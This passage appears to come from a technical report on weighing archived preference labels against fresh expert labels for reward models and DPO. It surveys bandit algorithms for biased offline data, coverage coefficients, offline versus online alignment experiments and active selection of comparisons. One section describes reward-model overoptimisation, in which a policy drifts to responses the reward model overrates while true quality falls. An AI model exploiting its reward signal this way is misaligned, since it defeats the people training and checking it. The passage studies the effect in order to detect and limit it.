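This is the same as counting the archive as its effective number of labels. With a 5-point shift, each of the 20,000 archived labels counts for 1/201 of a fresh one. If the team has 200 fresh labels, the archive gets a weight of 33%, and the typical error is 2.9 points. The error would be 3.5 points with fresh labels alone and 5.0 points with all 20,200 labels weighted equally. With a 1-point shift, the archive's weight is 92%, and weighting all the labels equally barely increases the error.

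The weights depend on t, which is hard to estimate. Oberst and colleagues point out that the difference between the archived and fresh averages, which a team might use to estimate the shift, is at least as uncertain as the fresh average. A team with enough fresh labels to measure the shift well this way hardly needs the archive. Pooling the labels unless a significance test finds a difference is also risky, because with 200 fresh labels a standard test would miss a 5-point shift about 70% of the time.

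They also compared several methods that estimate the weights from the data. When only one quantity is being estimated, no method can beat fresh data alone at every size of shift. In one simulation, their own method helped until the shift reached about two standard errors of the fresh estimate. Most methods did worst when the shift was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to make the estimate worse but still hard to detect.

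Rating archived pairs again helps with this. Suppose the summary won 55% of the old labels in a random audit sample but only 52% in the whole archive. The sample probably contains too many pairs that favour the summary, so the team should lower its new estimate by part of those 3 points. The correction works even if the old labels are biased, as long as they correlate with the new ones. When win rates are near 50% and the archive agrees with current experts at rate c, an audit of m pairs is worth about m / (1 − (2c − 1)²) fresh labels. An audit of 200 pairs is therefore worth about 238 fresh labels at 70% agreement and 556 at 90%. The team doesn't need to know t, but the answer applies only to the kind of responses in the archive.

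### From one number to a trained model

A reward model has to learn many quantities at once, and each can shift by a different amount. Suppose half of the 20,000 labels are about contracts and half about tax, and the typical shift across both is 5 points. If both topics shifted by 5 points, each half is worth about 99 fresh labels. If only tax shifted, by 7.1 points, the typical shift is still 5 points, but the tax half is worth 50 fresh labels and the contracts half is worth all 10,000.

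Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* for problems where the reward is a weighted sum of features. They construct three problems with identically distributed archives and the same overall limit on the shift. In one, a single fixed choice is best throughout. In the other two, a small hidden bias determines which choice is best, and a learner can discover the bias's direction only by trying the options. To address this, they set a separate limit on the shift for each direction in the space of features. A team can do something similar by estimating t separately for each topic and for features such as length.

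Training also amplifies small biases in the labels, so a shift can push the policy towards responses unlike any in the archive. An estimate of t from archived pairs no longer applies to those responses.

The table's figures don't carry over to a reward model, since an archive worth 100 fresh labels for estimating one win rate will not necessarily train a reward model as well as 100 fresh labels would. The limit still applies, however. Wherever standards have shifted, extra archived labels soon stop helping, and the team gains more by reducing the shift or giving those labels less weight.

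### MIN-UCB: using the archive only when it helps

Often a team needs a decision rather than an accurate estimate. If it is choosing among four memo formats, it can stop testing a format as soon as that format is clearly worse than another. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Here the arms are the formats, and the reward could be 1 when a memo in the chosen format beats a fixed reference memo and 0 otherwise. Regret is the total reward lost by not picking the best arm every time.

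*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) studies a learner that starts with an archive of past rewards, whose averages may differ from the current ones. The paper's algorithm, MIN-UCB, needs a number V for each arm, the largest possible difference between that arm's archived and current averages.

1. Try each arm once.
2. Using fresh rewards only, compute an upper confidence bound for each arm, a value that the arm's true average is very unlikely to exceed.
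3. Compute another upper bound from the archived and fresh rewards together, adding an allowance for the shift.
4. Keep the smaller of the two bounds.
5. Pick the arm whose remaining bound is highest, record the reward, and return to step 2.

For an arm with m fresh and n archived rewards, the bounds are:

```
fresh only:    fresh average  + √(L/m)
with archive:  pooled average + √(L/(m + n)) + V·n/(m + n)
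```

L sets the level of confidence and grows slowly over time. If V is correct, the true average is very likely below both bounds, so the learner can safely keep the smaller one. An arm's bound is high either because the arm is good or because the learner has little information about it, and both are reasons to try it.

Suppose L = 10, V = 0.1, the archive holds 20,000 rewards, and the fresh and pooled averages are equal. After 100 fresh rewards, the margin is 0.32 without the archive and 0.12 with it, so MIN-UCB uses the archive. After about 700 fresh rewards, the margin is smaller without the archive, so MIN-UCB stops using it. No archive, however large, can give a smaller margin than L/V² fresh rewards would, which is 1,000 here. This limit has the same form as s²/t².

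How much the archive saves depends on Δ, the gap between an arm's average and the best arm's. In Cheung and Lyu's guarantee, the number of times the learner can avoid trying a worse arm is proportional to:

```
n · max(1 − ω/Δ, 0)²,   where ω = V + (archived average − current average)
```

Suppose Δ is 0.3 and V is 0.1. If there is no shift, the squared factor is 0.44. If the archive overrates the bad arm by 0.1, the factor falls to 0.11. If it underrates the arm by 0.1, the factor is 1, because an error in that direction helps rule the arm out. If V is 0.3 and there is no shift, the factor is 0, so an overcautious bound can make an accurate archive useless.

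Their simulations with four arms fit this. When V was 0.1, a larger archive brought larger gains over plain UCB, the standard algorithm that uses only the fresh bound. The archive's size made little difference when V was 0.3. As V grew looser, MIN-UCB's performance leveled off at that of plain UCB, while methods that always used the archive were less stable.

### Why the bound has to come first

Cheung and Lyu prove that no method can start with no bound and use the fresh rewards to decide whether to trust the archive without risk. They compare two situations with the same archive, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. In the first, the archive is right, and a method can beat plain UCB only by trying arm 2 less often. In the second, arm 2 has become slightly better, and the same method tries it too rarely to find out, so its regret is larger than plain UCB's. Even an infinitely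 large archive would not help, because it would only give the old averages exactly.

Two later papers handle an unknown bound, but with weaker guarantees. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* gives a method whose average loss per decision always shrinks towards zero. The method beats purely online learning when the shift is small, but is not guaranteed to match it when the shift is large. Han and colleagues learn the limits for each direction from the archived and fresh data together, and keep the worst-case guarantee of online learning. But their allowance for the shift includes the uncertainty in the fresh data, so it is widest at the start, when the archive could help most.

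A team with an archive has to get V from an audit or from knowledge of how the labels were made. If current experts disagree with 20% to 30% of the old labels, an audit of 200 pairs measures the average shift to within about 6 to 8 points, so even if it finds no shift, the team can't safely set V much below 0.07. That bound is tight enough to help separate two formats whose win rates differ by 15 points, but too loose to help when they differ by 5. An archive has no rewards for a newly introduced format, so MIN-UCB treats that format exactly as plain UCB would.

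### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

A team choosing a permanent format may care more about finding the right one with few judgments than about regret. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, adapt the idea to this goal. Their algorithm, LUCB-H, computes upper and lower bounds for each arm with and without the archive, then keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound. It samples the two arms with the highest upper bounds and stops when the leader's lower bound reaches the other's upper bound.

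The archive improves the guarantee only when ω is below a quarter of the gap, a stricter condition than MIN-UCB's. In simulations with five arms, LUCB-H needed far fewer samples than the standard algorithm when the archive overstated the best arm's lead, and about the same number when the archive ranked the arms wrongly. Yang and colleagues also prove that without a known bound, any method that gains from a good archive can do worse than online learning when the archive is misleading.

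Thompson sampling handles uncertainty differently, by drawing a random value for each arm from the range that the data make plausible and picking the arm with the highest draw. A draw can be too low as well as too high, so taking the smaller of two draws could make the algorithm miss the best arm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead take the median of three values: a draw based on fresh data, a draw based on pooled data and raised to allow for the shift, and the plain average of the fresh rewards. If the archive is badly wrong, the pooled draw tends to be the outlier, so the median excludes it.

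The Anchor-TS algorithm also gains from archived data on the best arm, which does not improve MIN-UCB's guarantee in the same way. This matters because an archive from a reasonably good older model may contain many good responses. In one set of tests with ten arms, the archive rated the best arm at 0.5 when its true value was 0.8, and the others at 0.6 when their true value was 0.5. Anchor-TS had lower regret than MIN-UCB and the purely online methods throughout. It did slightly worse than simple pooling when the archive was accurate, large and evenly spread over the arms, because it still requires some fresh data.

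Linear bandits are closer to reward modelling, because each reward depends on features that many options share. LinOtO, the algorithm in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026), switches between a cautious action, which has the highest lower bound, and an optimistic one, which has the highest upper bound. Each cautious action adds to an exploration budget, and LinOtO takes the optimistic action whenever that budget can cover the possible loss compared with a baseline from the archive.

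LinOtO therefore relies on the archive early and explores more as the number of rounds grows. In simulations where the archive contained only inferior actions, it stayed close to the cautious strategy over 1,000 rounds, but over 8,000 it explored enough to nearly match the optimistic one. This suggests that a team with few judgments left should rely more on its archive, but only if the archive is sound. LinOtO assumes there is no shift, and its "safe" baseline may be unsafe if there is one.

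*Online Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits with Offline data*, by Vijayan, Shanmugam and colleagues, describes how much of the feature space an archive covers using an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions the archive covers poorly. If 5 of 20 directions are poorly covered, the main term in the paper's regret guarantee is about half what it would be without an archive.

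All the main algorithms here assume numerical rewards.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about the shift | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| MIN-UCB | A known bound for each arm | Numerical rewards without extreme outliers |
| LUCB-H | A known bound for each arm | Numerical rewards, normally distributed with known variance |
| Anchor-TS | A known bound for each arm | Numerical rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Ellipsoidal-MINUCB, by Han and colleagues | A bound for each direction, known or learned | Numerical rewards between 0 and 1, linear in the features |
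| LinOtO | No shift | Numerical rewards, linear in the features |

Preference labels are rarer in this literature. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that earlier work on archives in bandit problems either leaves out archived preferences or only tries to identify the best arm. *Learning Across the Gap* uses archived rewards to speed up learning from fresh preferences, or archived preferences to speed up learning from fresh rewards, but does not combine archived and fresh preferences. The algorithm by Agnihotri and colleagues, which takes the rater's competence as an input, is one of the few that learn from both.

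Preference labels show only the gaps between responses, so a bound on the shift would have to cover every gap. Comparing each option with one fixed reference avoids this, because the reward is then 1 if the option beats the reference and 0 otherwise, and MIN-UCB applies directly. An archive can supply such rewards only if the old raters compared the same options with that same reference.

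## Deciding whether the archive is enough on its own

An archive can match current experts' standards exactly and still be useless for a new model if the new model's responses are unlike the archived ones. Suppose raters compared two styles of legal memo, A and B, 10,000 times and chose B in 73% of cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward is then 1 higher than A's, with a margin of error of about 0.04. The new model writes in a third style, C. C's reward could be 5 above B's or 5 below A's, and the 10,000 labels would be equally probable either way. More comparisons of A with B would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't help rank C.

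A reward model will score C anyway, because it can score any text. The score depends on what C has in common with A and B, and sometimes that is enough. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-feature example in which A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, going from B to C changes it by the same amount as going from A to B, so experts who prefer B to A must also prefer C to B. If memo A has no citations, B has five and C has ten, the same conclusion is reasonable but may be wrong, since someone who likes five citations may find ten excessive. And if C includes a table of risks, which neither A nor B has, the labels give no information about that feature.

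DPO has a further weakness. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses being compared, A and B. A policy that produces A 40% of the time and B 60% therefore has the same loss as one that produces A 4%, B 6% and a third response, C, 90%. Song and colleagues prove that DPO does not rule out a drift towards C, even when it has learned the rewards of A and B almost perfectly and the starting model never produces C.

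Reinforcement learning against a reward model is better protected, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. If the starting model writes C once in a thousand times and otherwise splits evenly between A and B, the policy that writes C 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 5.9, compared with 0.02 for the policy that never writes C. With β at 0.1, its penalty is 0.59 reward points larger. The reward model would have to score C about 0.65 above the mix of A and B for the policy with 90% C to have the higher reward after the penalty.

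### Putting a number on coverage

The concentrability coefficient compares how often a target policy gives a response with how often that response appears in the archive. Chen and colleagues use a version that looks only at the best policy:

```
C* = max over responses y of  π*(y) / μ(y)
```

Here π* is the best policy and μ is the distribution of archived responses. If the best policy always picks one memo format, C* is 1 divided by that format's share of the archive. The smallest possible value is 1, which means the archive matches the best policy's output. If the best format is missing from the archive, C* is infinite.

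For a choice among K formats based on N archived ratings, with average rewards between 0 and 1, they give this guarantee, which fails with probability at most δ:

```
reward lost by not picking the best format ≤ 4·√( C*·log(4K/δ) / N )
```

| Best format's share of the archive | C* | Guaranteed limit on the loss, with 20,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.68 |
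| 0% | Infinite | None |

The table assumes four formats and δ = 0.05. These limits are loose, but the pattern is useful. N/C* is the number of ratings for the best format, so a large archive that rarely includes good responses is no better than a small one that often includes them.

The guarantee also requires a cautious learner. Chen and colleagues give an example with two formats. The good one has a true average of 1 and many ratings, and the bad one has a true average of 0 and a single rating. Because ratings are noisy, a learner that picks the format with the higher observed average chooses the bad one at least 7.5% of the time, however many ratings the good one has. A cautious learner instead picks the format whose average has the highest lower bound. Researchers call this rule pessimism, and LinOtO's cautious action is based on it.

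Preference labels need a different coefficient, because they show only gaps between rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the target policy with a baseline policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates their definition, which in simplified notation is:

```
error(y, y') = true reward gap between y and y' − gap according to reward model r

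C = max over r of   E[ error(y, y') ],  y from the target, y' from the baseline
                    ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                    √E[ error(y, y')² ],  both responses from the archive
```

If the result is negative, the coefficient C is set to 0. The coefficient is the largest error that a candidate reward model can make about the target policy's advantage, relative to its typical error on archived pairs. In the example with two features, suppose the baseline is response B and the target policy always writes response C. Any error about the pair A and B then carries over in full to the pair B and C, so the coefficient is 1. If response C has a feature of its own, a reward model can be perfect on every archived pair and still be wrong about response C, so the coefficient is infinite.

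The coefficient multiplies the error in the guarantees. Song and colleagues bound the policy's loss by a constant times C·√ε. Here ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on archived responses, and C is a related coefficient based on ratios of probabilities. More archived labels reduce ε but leave C unchanged. For DPO, C has to cover every possible policy. For a reward model with bounded scores followed by reinforcement learning, it has to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

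That region can still be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which allows a response to become 485 million times as likely as it was under the starting model. Song and colleagues also assume that the starting model produced the archived responses. An archive from an older model violates this assumption, so its coverage may be worse than in their analysis.

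Zhan and colleagues' method needs coverage of only one target policy, and they prove that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. The method keeps every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across those models. This is hard to compute for a language model. Chen and colleagues describe a more practical form of pessimism called value-incentivized preference optimisation, which adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the policy towards a baseline's responses.

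### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward model overoptimisation occurs when training pushes a policy so hard towards high scores that its true quality falls. Poor coverage causes this because a reward model makes larger errors on responses unlike those in its training data, and a policy that searches for high scores will find the responses the reward model overrates most.

Suppose a policy can choose among 100 familiar responses with a true quality of 0 and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true quality of −1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the familiar responses and 1 on the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest score is about 0.5 among the familiar responses and 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the policy will usually pick an unfamiliar one. Its score then rises by about one point even though its true quality falls by one, and the fall isn't visible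 in the training log.

Early in training, the policy mostly gives responses like those in the archive, and for these a higher score usually means a better response. So true quality typically rises at first and then falls. The KL penalty delays the fall, but a team that watches only the reward model's score can't tell when it starts.

### What the 2017 and 2024 comparisons ruled out

The case against relying on an archive goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. Agents did poorly when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

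A program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward supplied the labels in this test, 700 for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each game. So neither careless or inconsistent raters nor a smaller number of labels can explain the failure. But the early clips came from untrained agents, which is about as bad as an archive can be. A team whose archive holds a competent model's legal memos starts from a much better position, so this experiment wasn't enough to support the conclusion that feedback generally has to be interleaved with training.

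Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful comparison with language models in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabelled each dataset with an 11-billion-parameter model and treated its preferences as ground truth. They trained one group of policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the other group, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's own responses during training. Both groups used the same loss function.

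Policies trained on their own responses reached a higher peak win rate than policies trained on archived ones on all four datasets, and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. In both groups, the true win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap between the groups.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
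|---|---|---|
| The policy's own responses cover more | Save them with their labels, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Archived responses are too weak | Replace both responses in each pair with a strong policy's | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Measure how well each policy ranks archived pairs | Offline policies ranked them better but wrote worse responses |
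| The loss function is to blame | Train the policy only to imitate the winning response | Gap remained, except on chat |
| The policies are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | Gap narrowed slowly |

The evidence that coverage doesn't explain the gap between offline and online training is weaker than it appears from the first row. When the policy only imitated winning responses, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. On two of the three tasks, larger policies trained on the shuffled data also came closer to the online result. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for today's models, which are far larger than the ones in this experiment.

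Having at least one response in each pair come from the starting model helped offline training most. The order of the data also mattered, but a little shuffling did no harm. For a team with an archive, the first finding suggests that labels on responses from the model it is about to train are more useful than labels on responses from a very different model, even a better one.

Tang and colleagues' online policies got all their feedback from a preference model trained on the archived pairs, with no new labels from the judge. For budgeting expert time, both groups were therefore offline. The experiment shows that a team can get more out of an archive without buying new labels, but it does not measure what new expert labels would add.

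### When strong archived responses matter more

More recent results are more favorable to archives. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) took a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

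| Preferred response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred response added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 3. In another test, widening the quality gap within each pair while keeping the preferred responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. On-policy data did not make up for weak preferred responses in the archive. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were strong, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weak.

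Pan and colleagues also give a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. The theorem can't hold exactly for a neural network, because training on one response changes the probabilities of others. Tang and colleagues saw the archived winners become less likely during training, so probability must have moved to other responses. The theorem is still a useful warning in practice, because DPO gets no direct signal about whether those other responses are good.

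Strong responses hardly helped in Tang and colleagues' experiment but were the main source of improvement in Pan and colleagues'. Contrast within the pairs is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues also tried pairing a strong policy's responses with a weaker one's, without success. The experiments differ in model, loss function and judge. My best guess is that the starting model explains the different results, but neither paper tests that.

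*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) supports the idea that the starting model matters. On-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper attributes this difference to two stages of alignment, an early one in which a model benefits from diverse responses and a later one in which it benefits from high-quality ones. An archive with responses from several models would suit the early stage. In the 2026 version of his book, Lambert says that practitioners assume on-policy preference data is best, but that the need for it is "not well documented".

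### The case for staying offline

A team that uses only archived labels can start training today instead of waiting for experts, and can try ten versions of its method in the time one delivery of new labels would take. Because every run uses the same labels, a difference between two runs comes from the method or from chance, and repeating the runs shows how much is chance. With an online strategy, each run collects different labels, so repeating an experiment uses more of the expert budget.

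A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. The team can inspect every label before the model learns from it, remove those based on an old rule and retrain. If the model later behaves badly, the team can search the exact data it was trained on. New labels are not always better. Lambert describes teams whose contracts required them to keep collecting labels for responses from models they no longer trusted.

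An archive that contains strong responses can give good results. Chen and colleagues note that imitating the archive may be enough when C* is close to 1. Pan and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a model on only the best responses, without any comparisons. It scored 35.8, while a form of DPO that compared the same responses with the current model's own scored 37.6.

An offline strategy can also use responses that nobody has labelled. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on archived labels with DPO and applies a KL penalty to fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, it raised the win rate from 42% to 46% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44% to 51% for one with 2.8 billion. HyPO needs no new expert judgments, though many papers would call it a hybrid method. A team should try it, or have a reward model label the policy's own responses,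 before concluding that its archive has nothing more to offer. Asghari and colleagues' results suggest that well-timed new labels may add much more.

### Checks before buying labels

Training a policy on the archive takes few resources, so a team can begin by training a trial policy and checking how well the archive covers both its responses and the starting model's. Checking both matters because coverage that is good before training can be poor afterwards.

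The most direct check is the reward model's accuracy on current outputs. The team trains a reward model on the archive, leaving out the pairs in its audit sample, and has experts compare about 200 pairs of the trial policy's responses. It then compares the model's accuracy on these pairs and on the audited ones, using the current experts' answers for both, because using the old labels for the archived pairs could lead it to mistake a preference shift for a lack of coverage. With 200 pairs in each set, a fall from 75% to 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The new judgments take about 16 hours at 4.7 minutes each.

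A fall in accuracy may only mean that the new responses are harder to tell apart. To check this, the team can have a second expert rate some of the pairs, because agreement between experts would then fall too. Good accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on the few highest-scoring responses, which training will favour. To test those, the team can generate 16 responses to a prompt and ask experts to compare the top-scoring one with another chosen at random. If experts prefer the top-scoring response only about half the time, more training on that score is unlikely to help. A good result applies only to the policy tested, because accuracy fell in Tang and colleagues' experiment as the policy moved further away.

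Measuring disagreement within an ensemble takes no expert time. The team trains several reward models on different random samples of the archive, as Christiano and colleagues did with three, and measures how often the models rank a pair differently. If they disagree much more on current outputs than on held-out archived pairs, that suggests the archive covers current outputs poorly. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models learned from the same archive and can share its mistakes. If the old raters favoured long answers, every model will too. Christiano and colleagues called their measure a crude approximation of uncertainty, and found that using it to choose comparisons made results worse on some tasks.

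Checking how likely the archived responses are under the current policy takes even less effort. The team compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) for archived responses with the average for the policy's own. Total log-probabilities are harder to interpret because small differences per token add up. A difference of 0.1 per token over 500 tokens multiplies the probability of the whole response by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. For the same reason, a concentrability coefficient calculated from probability ratios is not useful for long responses.

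A low likelihood suggests that the policy has moved away from the archive, but a high one does not show that the archive covers the policy's output. A policy that writes style A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60% can assign archived memos in A and B a fairly high likelihood, even though nobody has rated style C. If the old model is still available, the team should also measure how likely the new responses are under that model, which would expose the problem. Likelihood can also be low for harmless reasons, such as a change in formatting, and Tang and colleagues saw it fall for the preferred archived responses even when training improved the policy. It also doesn't measure whether the labels are right.

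Only the accuracy check uses current experts' judgments, so it should carry the most weight. If accuracy doesn't fall on the trial policy's responses and experts prefer the highest-scoring ones, the team can reasonably stay offline and use the saved hours for a test set. If accuracy falls only on certain topics or styles, those need new labels, and the archive may still be enough for the rest.

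## Choosing which new comparisons to request

Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so 1,000 prompts make 120,000. Experts who spend 4.7 minutes on each pair can judge about 1,280 of them in 100 hours. The simplest plan is to pick two random responses to each prompt. Active learning tries to pick the pairs whose labels would teach the model most. Asghari and colleagues report that active learning cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five in earlier studies on language models, and by a factor of more than ten in their own.

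### Four ways to collect the same labels

Asghari and colleagues started four procedures from the same fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The procedures differ mainly in how soon a label can affect the next question.

| Procedure | Source of the responses | Reward model training | Policy training | Pair for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | One run on all the labels | One run, after the reward model is finished | Two random responses |
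| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | A fresh run every 400 batches | A fresh run every round | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | A small step every 64 labels | Small steps every 64 labels | Two at random out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The same, plus an ensemble | The same as online | The two out of sixteen on which the ensemble's predictions vary most |

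The policy update is similar in all four. For two responses Y and Y', the reward model predicts the probability p that Y would win, and the policy then changes by:

```
(p − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(Y)  −  β · (gradient of the penalty for leaving the anchor)
```

∇log π(Y) is the direction that makes Y more likely. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own parameters, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes. ε is zero in the offline and periodic procedures and a small positive number in the other two.

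Suppose p is 0.8. The update runs on the pair in both orders, so Y gets a push of +0.3 and Y' gets −0.3. If ε is 0.05, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25. Without this term, the paper's "affirmative nudge", online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier saved version avoided it, but both gave a worse policy than the nudge did. The collapse likely happened because pushing a response down doesn't control which responses gain the probability it loses, and some of them may be worse than either response in the pair. The nudge makes the upward pushes larger than the downward ones.

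The online procedures also get more training out of each label. After every batch, the reward model scores all sixteen responses to each prompt, and the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The policy then trains on 64 more prompts that have no labels. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive.

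### Asking where the ensemble disagrees

The information-directed procedure adds 200 small networks to the reward model, two for each member of a 100-member ensemble. These networks share the reward model's main layers, so they add less than 5% to its parameter count. Each member's score includes the outputs of a fixed random network and a network trained on the labels. Training makes the members' predictions more similar, but the random networks keep them different where there are few labels.

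For each prompt, every ensemble member predicts the probability that one response would beat the other in each of the 120 pairs. The rater gets the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the members, as measured by variance.

For example, suppose three members each assign rewards to four legal memos. All three give memos A and B a reward of 1 and memo D a reward of −2, but their rewards for memo C are 3, 1 and −1.

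| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A beats D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| C beats A | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.097 |
| C beats D | 99% | 95% | 73% | 0.013 |

The rule picks the comparison of C with A. If the expert prefers C, training moves the second and third members towards the first. Comparing C with D involves the same uncertainty about C, but all three members expect C to win, so the expert's answer would probably reveal little.

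The average prediction is 50% both for A against B and for C against A. A rule that looked for predictions near 50% would rank them equally, although all the members already agree on 50% for A against B. *Beyond Labels* (2026) instead subtracts the average uncertainty of the members' own predictions from the uncertainty of the average prediction. The difference is the information expected from the answer, which is 0 bits for A against B, 0.32 for C against A and 0.10 for C against D.

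Asghari and colleagues give an example from a prompt that asked whether a comment was negative or positive. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The measured gain and the projected one

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from coding to reading comprehension. The information-directed procedure used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate against the starting model achieved with 200,000 offline labels.

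The paper also projects a gain of 1,000 times at one million labels, which nobody has measured. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

```
w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)
```

The two fitted numbers are a, the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b, which sets how fast the curve then approaches 100%. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels grows to a thousandfold gain at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The thousandfold projection also requires the offline curve to remain accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. A team with a few thousand expert judgments can ignore the projection, since its budget is far below the measured range.

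The tenfold gain was measured under very favorable conditions, with a simulated rater. The simulator samples its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes mistakes on close pairs in exactly the way the reward model assumes, and it uses the same reward function for every label. The same simulator also judged the final policies, so any quirk they learned from it counted as quality.

Tired experts would reduce the gain. If an expert guesses on a share q of the pairs, the members' predicted probabilities for that expert's answers, once adjusted for guessing, all move towards 50%, and their variance is multiplied by (1 − q)². At 30% guessing, about half the variance remains. The ensemble has no information about the guessing, so it is fitted to guesses as if they were real choices.

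Drifting standards may be a bigger problem for online than for offline training. A team that fixes its set of pairs before labeling begins can show them to experts in random order, so a gradual change in standards affects all kinds of response equally. In an online run, experts label each week's responses that same week. If they have become stricter about citations by the sixth week, the reward model can't distinguish that from a change in the memos. Having experts relabel the same few pairs every week would at least reveal the drift.

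Simulators can be harsher than this one. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives its simulated raters five faults at once: short-sightedness, randomness, mistakes, skipped questions and ties. Reward models trained on their labels differed substantially from the perfect rater's standard. But none of these faults makes a rater's standards change over time, so even this test would not detect the drift that occurs in archives and long projects.

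### Uncertain pairs or clear differences

A different rule produced better fine-tuned models in the broadest comparison so far. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, then used different rules to pick two of the 30 responses for a large language model to judge. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model.

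| Rule | Pair it picks | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
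| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a tiny model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The DPO column is the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the last column is the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. DRTS and DeltaUCB are the paper's own rules. Both still use an ensemble's uncertainty, but to select pairs that could have a clear winner. In the example with four memos, DeltaUCB would pick C against D, which the variance rule does not select.

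InfoMax is the closest of these to Asghari and colleagues' rule, but after DPO it did worse than random selection. The difference in setting probably explains this. InfoMax chose among 30 models and favoured small, erratic ones because their quality is hard to predict. Its winning responses averaged 3.7 out of 5, against 4.5 for random selection, and DPO then trained the model to imitate them. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, all sixteen responses came from the current policy, and the labels trained a reward model rather than the policy directly.

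So an uncertainty rule makes more sense for training a reward model, though even there the evidence is weak. InfoMax's advantage over random selection was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The advantage of their own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also looks less certain on this measure. Over five repeated runs, the two rules averaged 0.277 and 0.282 as reward models, about the same as random selection in the table. After DPO, they averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101, still more than double the gain from random selection.

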